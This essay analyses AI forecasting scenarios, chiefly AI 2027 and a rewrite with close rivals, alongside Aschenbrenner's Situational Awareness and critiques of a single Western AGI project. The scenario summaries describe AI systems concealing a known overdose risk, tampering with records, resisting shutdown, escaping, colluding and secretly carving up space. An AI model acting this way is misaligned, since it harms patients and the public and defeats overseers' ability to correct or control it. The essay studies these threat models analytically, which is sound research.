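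AI Futures Project's more recent *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, in significant part because it predicts smaller speed-ups before that point. If so, followers would have several more years before a lead of a few months could grow into a larger one.

Extra compute may also have diminishing returns. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, argues that low-budget models could approach the performance of high-budget ones, and that even the fastest-growing companies might gain little on prominent measures of capability. This would help a follower with fewer chips. But a small difference on these measures might still matter a lot in research, where one good idea can be worth more than many competent ones.

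### Experiments need chips

An AI can write the code for an experiment in seconds, but running the experiment still takes time and chips. In AI 2027, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because they have too few chips. Lifland thinks the project's newer model would give a speed-up of about 15 times even with unlimited coding labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists compute bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work as factors that could reduce the acceleration.

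If chips are the main limit on progress, two companies with equal compute can run about the same number of experiments. Having the better AI would then matter less, and followers would stay close to the leader.

Alexander replies that intelligence helps even when the number of chips doesn't change. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra compute, and most expected to work somewhat faster. The team thinks these modest gains would build on each other. Lifland puts more weight on research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A company whose AI has five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips.

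I expect a lead in coding to stop growing quickly because chips are limited, while a lead in research taste could keep growing for much longer. So whether a small overall lead keeps growing depends largely on whether the AI that is ahead also has noticeably better taste.

Better AI also speeds up research only after a delay, because the company has to train the new model, test it and put it to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats this delay as one of the factors that weaken the feedback. If a full round takes three months, a company one month ahead can't complete an extra round before its rival finishes the current one.

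### What followers can learn from the leader

So far the followers have had to discover everything for themselves. In practice they get a lot of help. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls this a slipstream in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a 2025 commentary on the scenario. The main ways it works are:

- **Staff moves.** A researcher who leaves for a rival takes along knowledge of what worked and, perhaps more usefully, what didn't. Non-disclosure agreements can't make anyone forget it.
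- **Conversation and publication.** Researchers talk shop with friends at other companies, and a paper can save every other company the failed experiments that came before it.
- **Espionage.** A spy can pass on ideas as the leader develops them, without having to steal any weights.
- **Imitation.** A release proves that something is possible, which tells rivals where to put their effort. They can also train their own models on the released model's outputs, a practice people often call distillation.

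Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. It still doubts that these ways of catching up would let a company overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because the leader can copy its followers too. It guesses that distillation might make up for a several-fold disadvantage. Dean's projections for 2027 put Google and xAI much closer to the leader than that, so such help could be enough for them.

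But most of this leakage happens at human speed. Suppose that every month a rival picks up a fifth of what it is missing. If the leader progresses at 1.5 times the ordinary rate and the rival at 1.3 times, the leader gains 0.2 months of ordinary progress each month. The gap settles at one month, because the rival then picks up 0.2 months of progress each month, which cancels the leader's gain. If the rates were 25 and 10 times instead, the gap would keep growing until it reached 75 months. The true figure would be lower, because a rival that learned that much would also speed up. Still, leakage that keeps developers level today could be far too slow to do so in a fast takeoff.

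A lead could grow even if followers learned the leader's methods instantly. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. A leader progressing at 50 times the ordinary rate would make more than twelve years of ordinary progress in that time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes both effects in a two-country model, in which the follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. It summarises the result as "Diffusion sets catch-up time, and speed keeps the lead." Catch-up time is how many months the leader would stay ahead if it stopped immediately. Better security should lengthen it, while a leader that slows down gives the follower more time to learn.

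How much rivals can copy depends partly on how close the race is. Harms expects companies to keep releasing their models because they need to attract staff and investors. Lifland expects a smaller gap between internal and public models if the race is close. A company with a big lead can protect it by keeping its best models private, but a company with a rival a month behind may have to release them, which helps the rival keep up. Assuming that the leader keeps its AI in-house therefore partly means assuming that it is already far ahead.

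### Regression to the mean

Harms's commentary on AI 2027 calls it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "largely within spitting distance of each other". Harms acknowledges that the AI 2027 team expects the gaps to widen as the advantage of having the best models compounds, but expects trailing companies to keep benefiting from the leader's progress, and predicts that they will be less than two months behind in January 2027.

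When Harms posted the commentary on the forum LessWrong, also as *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the team's own wargames don't treat the companies as one. He conceded that the race had begun to look more "neck-and-neck" over the previous six months, but still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. He argued that if the companies were level only because OpenAI had faltered, regression to the mean would restore a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

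Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Applying it here requires knowing how large an ordinary lead is, and the reply gives no reason to think it is a couple of months. OpenAI's early lead might have been the unusual result, as Lifland's more recent explanation suggests. In that explanation, OpenAI was ahead mostly because it had a head start in using much more compute, and a better guess about how evenly compute would spread might have led the team to expect a close race. If the head start has gone, there's no particular reason to expect the old gap to return.

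A better defence relies on chance rather than OpenAI's history. Even if companies are level on average, luck will almost always put one of them ahead. If each company's position varies independently around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, the average gap between first and second place is about two and a half months with three companies and about two months with five. Kokotajlo's "couple month lead" would then be quite normal, even though no company had a lasting advantage.

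Events since then offer this version some support, though the leader that emerged was Anthropic rather than OpenAI. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. But in April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* was already reporting that OpenAI's coding model had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's.

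Even so, the defence supports a smaller lead than the one in AI 2027. A couple of months is below the assumed range of three to nine months, and even if the lead were three months, a rival would still be in the race when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. A correction that takes "a few years" from 2025 might also arrive after the scenario is over.

A lead that comes from luck can also disappear by chance. It would decide the outcome only if takeoff happened to begin while the company was still ahead and then moved too fast for anyone else to catch up.

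## AI 2027 rewritten with three close American rivals

Steven Veld wrote the AI Futures Project's January 2026 rewrite of AI 2027 as part of a research training programme, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose what happens at each step. The rewrite has the same leading company, stolen model and misaligned Agent-4 as the original, so it is probably the closest thing to a test of AI 2027's assumption of a single leader.

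The two close rivals are called NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Veld treats their one-month lag and Agent-4's resistance to being shut down as the two main "independent variables". Smaller changes include slightly easier alignment and AIs that achieve more by persuasion and manipulation. Veld kept AI 2027's dates but thinks the story would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when takeoff starts.

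| | AI 2027 | Veld's version |
|---|---|---|
| Best US rivals | 3–9 months behind | 1 month behind in January 2027 |
| DeepCent before it steals Agent-2 | About 6 months behind | More than 6 months behind |
| Agent-4's response to a shutdown | Accepts it | Escapes and looks for allies |
| Difficulty of alignment | Baseline | Slightly easier |
| US government | Baseline | Somewhat more competent |
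| AI persuasion | Baseline | Larger role |
| Arrival of Agent-4 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| US projects at the end | One, under OpenBrain (slowdown ending) | One, under Elaris |

The one-month gap applies only at the start. OpenBrain is pulling away from both rivals by July or August, and in September it has a superhuman AI researcher while they don't. Veld never gives the gap in months again, but if it had grown to three months by September, OpenBrain's lead would be back within AI 2027's range. The story may therefore be a weaker test of a close race than it seems.

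### From a hospital accident to a shutdown

The companies respond to the close race by releasing more. In May and June 2027 their boards argue about whether to use their chips for research or for serving the best models to customers. The executives who want revenue win, since a company without customers or investors can't pay for its next datacenters. The new agents can do a large part of software engineering and other remote work. Profits and unemployment rise sharply, and public opinion of AI collapses.

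A hospital network then asks Neuro-2, NeuroMorph's model, to update software in its medication dispensers. To make the code faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely matters, and weeks later the resulting overdoses kill four patients in intensive care. NeuroMorph's logs show that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. The company withdraws Neuro-2, and people protest in several states. Congress requires AGI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security evaluations, and puts $1.5 billion into research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control (containing a model that might be misaligned).

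Early release is supposed to be one of the main effects of close rivals, but the timing barely differs from AI 2027. In that story, the AI Futures Project's first, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than its typical employee, in July 2027. Veld's companies release roughly comparable agents one or two months earlier. The public is also already paying attention to AI in AI 2027. OpenBrain's net approval is −35% that July, and after the leaked memo 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Veld mostly adds the accident. Such an accident is more likely when more companies release more models, but Agent-3-mini could have removed the same safety check.

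Some readers doubted that the deaths would change much. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people to cause the shift Veld describes. Veld replied that the public also becomes concerned because of job losses and because people are using models closer to the frontier, but agreed that the public might not care until it was too late.

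The three companies differ in how careful they are. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry more information than words but people can't read. Elaris values its reputation for reliability, so it sticks with readable text and falls behind. After the accident, NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. NeuroMorph also gets better at detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's findings to build Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the bad behaviour Elaris had seen in earlier attempts.

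In September Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain, much as it does in AI 2027, and in October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo. This time the government can call on another company's AI, so the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both, so they can't collude with the copies still working at the companies. In a week the two AIs carry out hundreds of tests, some of which no human team could have designed alone.

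Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

The mutual testing adds only a little, since it produces suggestive evidence but no proof, and OpenBrain's researchers in AI 2027 got that far with only the older Agent-3 to help them. Elara-3 is more useful as a replacement for Agent-4. The committee in AI 2027 had to choose between Agent-4 and a much weaker model while DeepCent was two months behind. Veld's President can give up Agent-4 and still have a model near the frontier, so stopping sacrifices much less capability. This is the most convincing benefit of a close race in the story,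 but it depends on the rival being close. A model nine months behind would be no better than the old ones OpenBrain already had.

### Mergers, an escape and a deal

Elaris and NeuroMorph have been discussing a merger since the summer, when OpenBrain began to pull away, and the leaked memo prompts them to merge in October. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the enlarged Elaris, and Elara-3 becomes its only flagship model. The merger reduces the number of leading American developers from three to two. In early November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which leaves Elaris as the only leader.

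AI 2027 has nothing like the voluntary merger. Two followers a month or two behind have a good reason to merge because together they might win, while followers nine months behind would probably lose even if they merged.

Meanwhile, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent it strikes a bargain with the company's misaligned AI, Deep-1, and helps it become the much more capable Deep-2. DeepCent later stops running Agent-4, but it has already escaped. In November Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The US threatens sanctions against anyone who accepts, and offers a share of its compute to countries that let inspectors into their datacenters. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4.

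The number of leading American developers falls to one, but the number of governments with a near-frontier AI rises from two to more than a dozen, an increase that a count of companies would not show.

In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American progress continues. The US has only just regained the lead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect to fall behind as the US uses its larger supply of chips, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do what it likes with the Earth, while Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the US and its allies.

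The two misaligned AIs get a larger share than their strength would justify because they are more willing to risk a war, even though they would probably lose it. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because Deep-2 has more compute and the Chinese leadership trusts it.

The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute until factories have made enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three rival AIs design to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 also enforces the division of space, which only the three AIs and a few senior Americans know about. Humanity later settles the galaxies, but it can never reach three quarters of space.

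The shutdown is bearable in the story because only 13% of the world's AI compute had been serving customers. Dean estimates that a single leading company will use the same share of its compute to serve customers at the end of 2027, partly because he expects the company to delay releasing its best models. In a race that pushes companies to release early, the share should be higher. If it were a third, as Dean estimates it was for OpenAI in 2024, shutting down 90% of the world's AI compute would take away most of the AI people were using.

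### Three effects of a close race

From writing the scenario, Veld identified three main effects of a narrow race between several companies:

- **Stronger race pressure.** Nobody wants to slow down, so companies put more compute into capabilities and less into alignment and control. Veld thinks this makes catastrophe more likely.
- **Earlier deployment.** Companies release powerful models sooner to raise money. Veld thinks this probably reduces both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of a few people gaining too much power, because a public that can see what AI does will scrutinise the companies more.
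- **More varied AIs.** Aligned and misaligned AIs both become more likely to appear. Veld is unsure whether this is good or bad overall.

Veld gave race pressure little weight in the plot, on the grounds that OpenBrain spent only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027 anyway. That figure comes from a section of Dean's supplement labelled "a best guess not an informed forecast", and it is a share of internal workloads, which exclude training runs and customer use. It amounts to between 1.4% and 1.9% of the leader's total compute in 2027.

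Rivals can't push a 3% safety budget down by much, but race pressure can do harm in other ways, such as making a company dismiss its safety team's memo or skimp on security. The two new companies also spend much more on safety than OpenBrain does, which is strange if close races drive safety spending down. An accident explains NeuroMorph's 9%, but Elaris spends 7% without having had one. The plot depends on this higher spending because one of the two companies has to succeed at alignment.

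The effect of variety among the companies is hard to predict. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of producing an aligned AI, independently of the others. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8^3), but it also raises the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 80% to over 99%. Having three companies is better only if an aligned AI can hold off the misaligned ones.

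Veld thinks aligned and misaligned AIs each have advantages. An aligned AI is telling the truth when it says it is aligned, which should help it under examination, and people who believe it will give it compute. A misaligned AI can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, and it doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law.

The companies' chances wouldn't be independent, because they train similar models in similar ways. For example, NeuroMorph adopts neuralese soon after OpenBrain does. That would put the chance of at least one success below 49%. Misaligned AIs may also help each other, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do, and each extra developer could provide more allies. Veld acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, who is more pessimistic than most of the team, doubted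 that Elara-3 would be so aligned.

### Why the ending looked familiar

Veld was surprised that the ending was so similar to AI 2027's slowdown branch. In AI 2027's summary of that branch, the US also gives China's misaligned AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but both "ran into various problems". Veld took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination.

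A simpler explanation is that the mergers undo Veld's change. By mid-November, the US again has one project with most of the country's compute, facing one Chinese project with a misaligned AI. This is close to the position in the slowdown branch after its own merger. The extra rivals can affect the story for only about ten months before the mergers remove them.

Consensus-1 comes from the race ending of AI 2027, so it doesn't depend on close American rivals either. That ending includes a box on how two sides that don't trust each other could gradually replace their AIs with one they designed together.

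Veld couldn't say whether the deal was more likely to hold or to collapse into a world war, and wrote the ending in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty is a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He thinks the US might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

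### What a clean test would hold fixed

The bigger problem is that Veld changed the rivals and Agent-4's behaviour at the same time. Two possible gaps and two possible reactions make four stories, and AI 2027 and Veld's version cover only two.

| | Agent-4 accepts the shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| US rivals 3–9 months behind | AI 2027, slowdown ending | – |
| Two US rivals 1 month behind | – | Veld's version |

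The effects of the two changes, close rivals and the escape, are confounded. They may even have cancelled each other out, since close rivals help the US by giving it Elara-3 when it has to give up Agent-4, while the escape hurts it by strengthening DeepCent and giving many other governments a powerful AI. The ending could therefore be similar to the original even if either change alone would have altered it a lot.

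The missing stories are fairly easy to guess. With close rivals and an obedient Agent-4, the US would switch to Elara-3 while still ahead of DeepCent, no dangerous model would spread around the world, and humanity would presumably keep far more than a quarter of space. With OpenBrain alone in the lead and a defiant Agent-4, the US would face Deep-2 with only Agent-3 to fall back on, and that model might be misaligned too. If these guesses are right, humanity loses three quarters of space because Agent-4 escapes, and the loss would have been larger without the close race.

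Veld had a good reason to change Agent-4's behaviour. Kokotajlo admits it's a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and thinks it would probably find some way to resist. In the original AI 2027, intelligence agencies already worry in August 2027 that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary, which is roughly what happens in Veld's story. But Agent-4's passivity is a flaw however many companies the scenario has, so Veld's story should be compared with a corrected AI 2027 in which OpenBrain is still far ahead and Agent-4 resists.

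A clean test would start from that corrected version and move only the rivals. It would hold fixed:

- Agent-4's goals, abilities and willingness to resist;
- the difficulty of alignment, with the same safety budget and the same chance of success at every company;
- the competence of the government and the persuasiveness of the AIs;
- DeepCent's lag and the quality of its spies;
- total American compute and the way the companies divide it;
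- the conditions under which the government forces a merger.

Compute is on the list because Veld seems to have changed it without saying so. OpenBrain has the most compute in AI 2027, but Veld mentions a "compute advantage" for Elaris, apparently over OpenBrain. Veld also fixed the date when Agent-4 arrives, which a clean test shouldn't do. A close race could delay Agent-4, because companies that use chips to serve customers have fewer left for research, or it could bring Agent-4 forward if the companies worked harder.

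One story per setting wouldn't be enough, since a fatal hospital accident is partly bad luck. Tabletop exercises would work better, because different groups could play many times from the same starting point, with the rivals one, three or nine months behind, and see how often each group shuts down Agent-4.

### Naming real companies

Elaris matters to Veld's plot more because it is careful than because it is a third company. A third company with OpenBrain's habits might have produced another Agent-4 a month or two later. This lends some support to a reader's proposal, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, to replace the invented companies with real ones. The reader counted four or five American companies at the frontier: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta, which the reader gave about a 5% chance of taking the lead. These companies have behaved differently, so the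 reader wanted a separate forecast for each possible leader. The companies in second, third and fourth place might also matter, as might mergers, such as one between Anthropic and xAI while Google leads and OpenAI stays independent.

The comments also describe a branching web tool that combines several of the project's scenarios and lets users set which companies lead on 1 January 2027. Veld welcomed the tool but doubted that such a structured app could incorporate many people's scenarios, because writers think about timelines and alignment so differently.

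Real names would let readers check a scenario's assumptions about safety budgets and release policies against what the companies do, but they wouldn't make it easier to choose a scenario. Five companies can finish in 120 different orders, before accounting for how many months apart they are or which of them merge.

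## Situational Awareness: the leading labs merge into one government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects American AI companies to merge before takeoff starts, whereas in both of the AI Futures Project's stories they merge when it is well under way. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be in charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, democracies to form a coalition, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his).

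| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026–27 | Frightened officials ask whether the US needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027–28 | The project is running, and a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site |
| 2028–29 | AI research speeds up enormously |
| 2030 | Superintelligence arrives |

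Aschenbrenner gives the number of leading labs only in a footnote about open-source AI, where he expects "2-3 or so leading players" because training clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the labs no longer publish their key algorithms. He expects open-source models to be a couple of years behind. He never estimates how far apart the leading labs will be, and the only leads he discusses at length are over China.

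### Why the government steps in

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that the project will happen whether people like it or not. Most of his argument is about why the project is necessary, though, and he assumes that officials will see the same reasons once AI has scared them enough. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will decide wars.
2. A private company can't stop China from stealing it.
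3. No private person should command such a powerful weapon.
4. The US can afford to be careful only if it has a clear lead over China.
5. So the government has to take charge, and it will.

*IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* illustrates the military stakes with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq and destroyed its army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress, but a one-year lead would require progress two or three times faster still. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's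 submarines and missile launchers, which is probably the most speculative step in his argument.

The argument about espionage is stronger. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights even after a private company's best crash programme, if theft were its top priority. Getting the chance below 10% would take more or less a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help.

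Aschenbrenner argues that a CEO with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He notes that the US controls its nuclear weapons through one chain of command, not by letting many companies have their own arsenals. Gibbons (2026), however, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Aschenbrenner argues that a slow government can act suddenly, citing March 2020, when the US shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The Manhattan Project was also slow to start. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to the President. These are good precedents for late and dramatic government action, but not for merging companies. During the pandemic, the government paid several vaccine makers but left them separate.

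### The lengths of lead

Aschenbrenner attaches consequences to several specific lengths of lead, which makes this part of his argument easier to check than most.

| Lead over China | Consequence |
|---|---|
| "Mere months" | Could be militarily decisive if AI improves very fast |
| 1–2 months | A breakneck race, with no room to get safety right |
| 1–2 years | A reasonable margin for safety |
| About 2 years | A "healthy lead" |
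| 1–3 years | Could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War |

He also suggests that the US might need to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that its AI is safe. A two-year lead would easily cover this delay, but a two-month lead wouldn't.

Aschenbrenner's figures don't cover leads between two months and a year, where most of the gaps in AI 2027 fall. In that scenario DeepCent is two months behind by August 2027, so by his standard the US has no margin for safety. In one ending the US slows down anyway and still wins, because it has far more compute. A lead in months may therefore be too narrow a measure of how cautious a country can be without losing.

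### One project or several supervised ones

Aschenbrenner makes a decent case that the government will get heavily involved, but he gives much less support for the claim that there will be only one project. He says the arrangement needn't be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but those two companies compete for contracts. He also suggests a joint venture between the labs, the cloud providers and the government, which would be closer to a merger.

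The individual premises have the same gap. Security requires guards, vetting and help from the intelligence agencies, all of which the government could provide at three labs. A ban on private control of superintelligence is compatible with several labs that all answer to the President. Aschenbrenner worries that competing labs will neglect security, because a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown to protect its secrets falls behind its rivals, but a rule that applied to every lab would also solve this problem.

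The better reasons Situational Awareness gives for a merger are coordination and compute. To use some of its lead for safety, the US would need all the labs to slow down together, and Situational Awareness argues that regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week. But a government strong enough to merge the labs could presumably also order all of them to pause.

Compute is harder to dismiss, because the government project would "use every GPU we can find". If three equal labs merged, they could triple the compute available for the largest training run. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so the merger would be worth roughly a year of algorithmic progress. Once AI makes ten years of algorithmic progress in one, as he expects, the same gain would equal only about five weeks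 of progress at that faster pace. This ignores any boost that the extra chips give to research itself. A merger therefore helps most if it happens early, which fits his view that the government should start sooner rather than later.

In the terms used earlier for degrees of support, Aschenbrenner argues for government involvement and mostly just states the merger. He tests neither.

### If the labs stay separate

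Much of the argument in *Situational Awareness* does not depend on the labs merging. Even if they stayed separate, superintelligence would matter just as much in a war, the labs would need the government's help against spies, and a long lead over China would be useful.

Competition between American labs would do the most damage to the idea of using the lead for safety, because a long lead over China doesn't help a lab with a close domestic rival. If the best American lab paused for six months, a second lab two months behind it would end up four months ahead without having paused, so the national lead would have added very little safety.

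If the labs stayed separate, China would also need to steal from only the least secure one, and any extra lead from pooling compute would disappear. The effect on the risk of a coup is less clear. A CEO who tried to seize power would face rivals with similar AI, whereas whoever controlled a merged project would have no domestic rival. Aschenbrenner relies on courts, Congress and soldiers who refuse illegal orders to prevent such a coup, but someone with superintelligence might not need soldiers.

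### Forethought's case against one project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares merging Western AGI development into one project with having several, and finds considerations on both sides.

| Issue | For one project | Against one project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No competing Western projects | Regulation could also limit racing, and rivals compete on safety and inspect each other's systems |
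| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the lead | More bureaucracy and less innovation, and China might centralise too |
| Concentration of power | Designers could add checks and balances | The project could abandon the checks, and no rival could expose a plot |
| Security | Fewer systems to defend, with more resources for each | A bigger prize attracts earlier and more serious attacks |

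Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad overall, because it would concentrate power too much. A single project wouldn't need to sell its best AI to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker tools. Somebody could also more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, since fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Forethought has little confidence in this view, but is more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good.

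The conclusion depends on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might prefer one project, because every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, or because a slow, bureaucratic project would give safety researchers more time.

An appendix disputes that the centralisation Aschenbrenner forecasts is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and defence contracts and public-private partnerships would let the government be heavily involved without a merger. To stop one lab from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained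 with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit how much leads compound without reducing the number of labs.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the race with China and says little about how many American labs take part in it. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this, then argues that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. China would have reason to attack American datacenters before the US finished building superintelligence. An AI that could overpower any army would be a disaster if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a handful of Americans would have decisive power over the rest.

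A merger could worsen the first and last of these dangers. Katzke and Futerman point out that the centralisation needed for extreme security would leave a country's AI development more vulnerable to a single attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too unstable, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. Katzke and Futerman reply with an example game in which each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and its rival scores 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected score is 10p for holding back and 1 + p for racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good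 enough.

But this result depends on the low score for a state that races alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were above 10, racing would always be better, which is close to what Aschenbrenner believes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the winner of the race would survive.

To avoid a Chinese attack, Aschenbrenner proposes that once the US is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to trust that promise just when it had the most reason to attack.

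### The forecast in December 2026

In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still separate companies, and no government project had absorbed them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still calling for a government takeover on 30 October. The forecast could still come true, since its window runs to the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner was right that the US government would become much more involved, and by the end of 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. But the government has so far dealt with the labs individually.

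The clearest example is the US government's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted military use of the company's AI, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would make Pentagon contractors certify that they don't use Claude in their Pentagon work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt the model. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also reported both threats. An expert quoted in The Daily Beast called the combination "incoherent", because one threat would ban Claude and the other would require it.

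This use of the Act would have given the government more control over a single lab without changing the number of labs. It is much narrower than the use in AI 2027, where the President invokes the Act to transfer whole datacenters to one company.

The dispute also gives officials a reason to want several labs. At the time, Claude was the only AI on the military's classified systems, and one defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". The Pentagon had signed a contract with xAI and was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google to get alternatives. If the labs had merged into one, there would have been no alternatives. But a lab under direct government command couldn't have refused, so the dispute might persuade other officials that Aschenbrenner was right.

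Officials have also discussed owning parts of the labs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "soft" nationalisation and opposes it because political decisions would replace competition. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested a much smaller stake of 5% in each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In October President Trump said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

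A 5% stake in each lab would give the government some income but little control. A 50% stake in each would be closer to what Aschenbrenner describes, because a common owner could tell the labs to share compute or pause together, though they could still remain separate companies.

Private investors have also taken on part of the funding that Aschenbrenner expected from Congress. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares Stargate, a private datacenter programme, with the Manhattan Project. Stargate's planned investment of roughly $100 billion a year is about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. The labs therefore have less need to merge to get public funding than Aschenbrenner expected, although he envisaged spending in the trillions.

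Forcing the labs to merge could take a long time. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, but the California ruling was still in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The courts still disagreed about a dispute with one company seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, which is longer than Aschenbrenner's entire six-month safety delay.

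## Takeover stories with one AI system and with many

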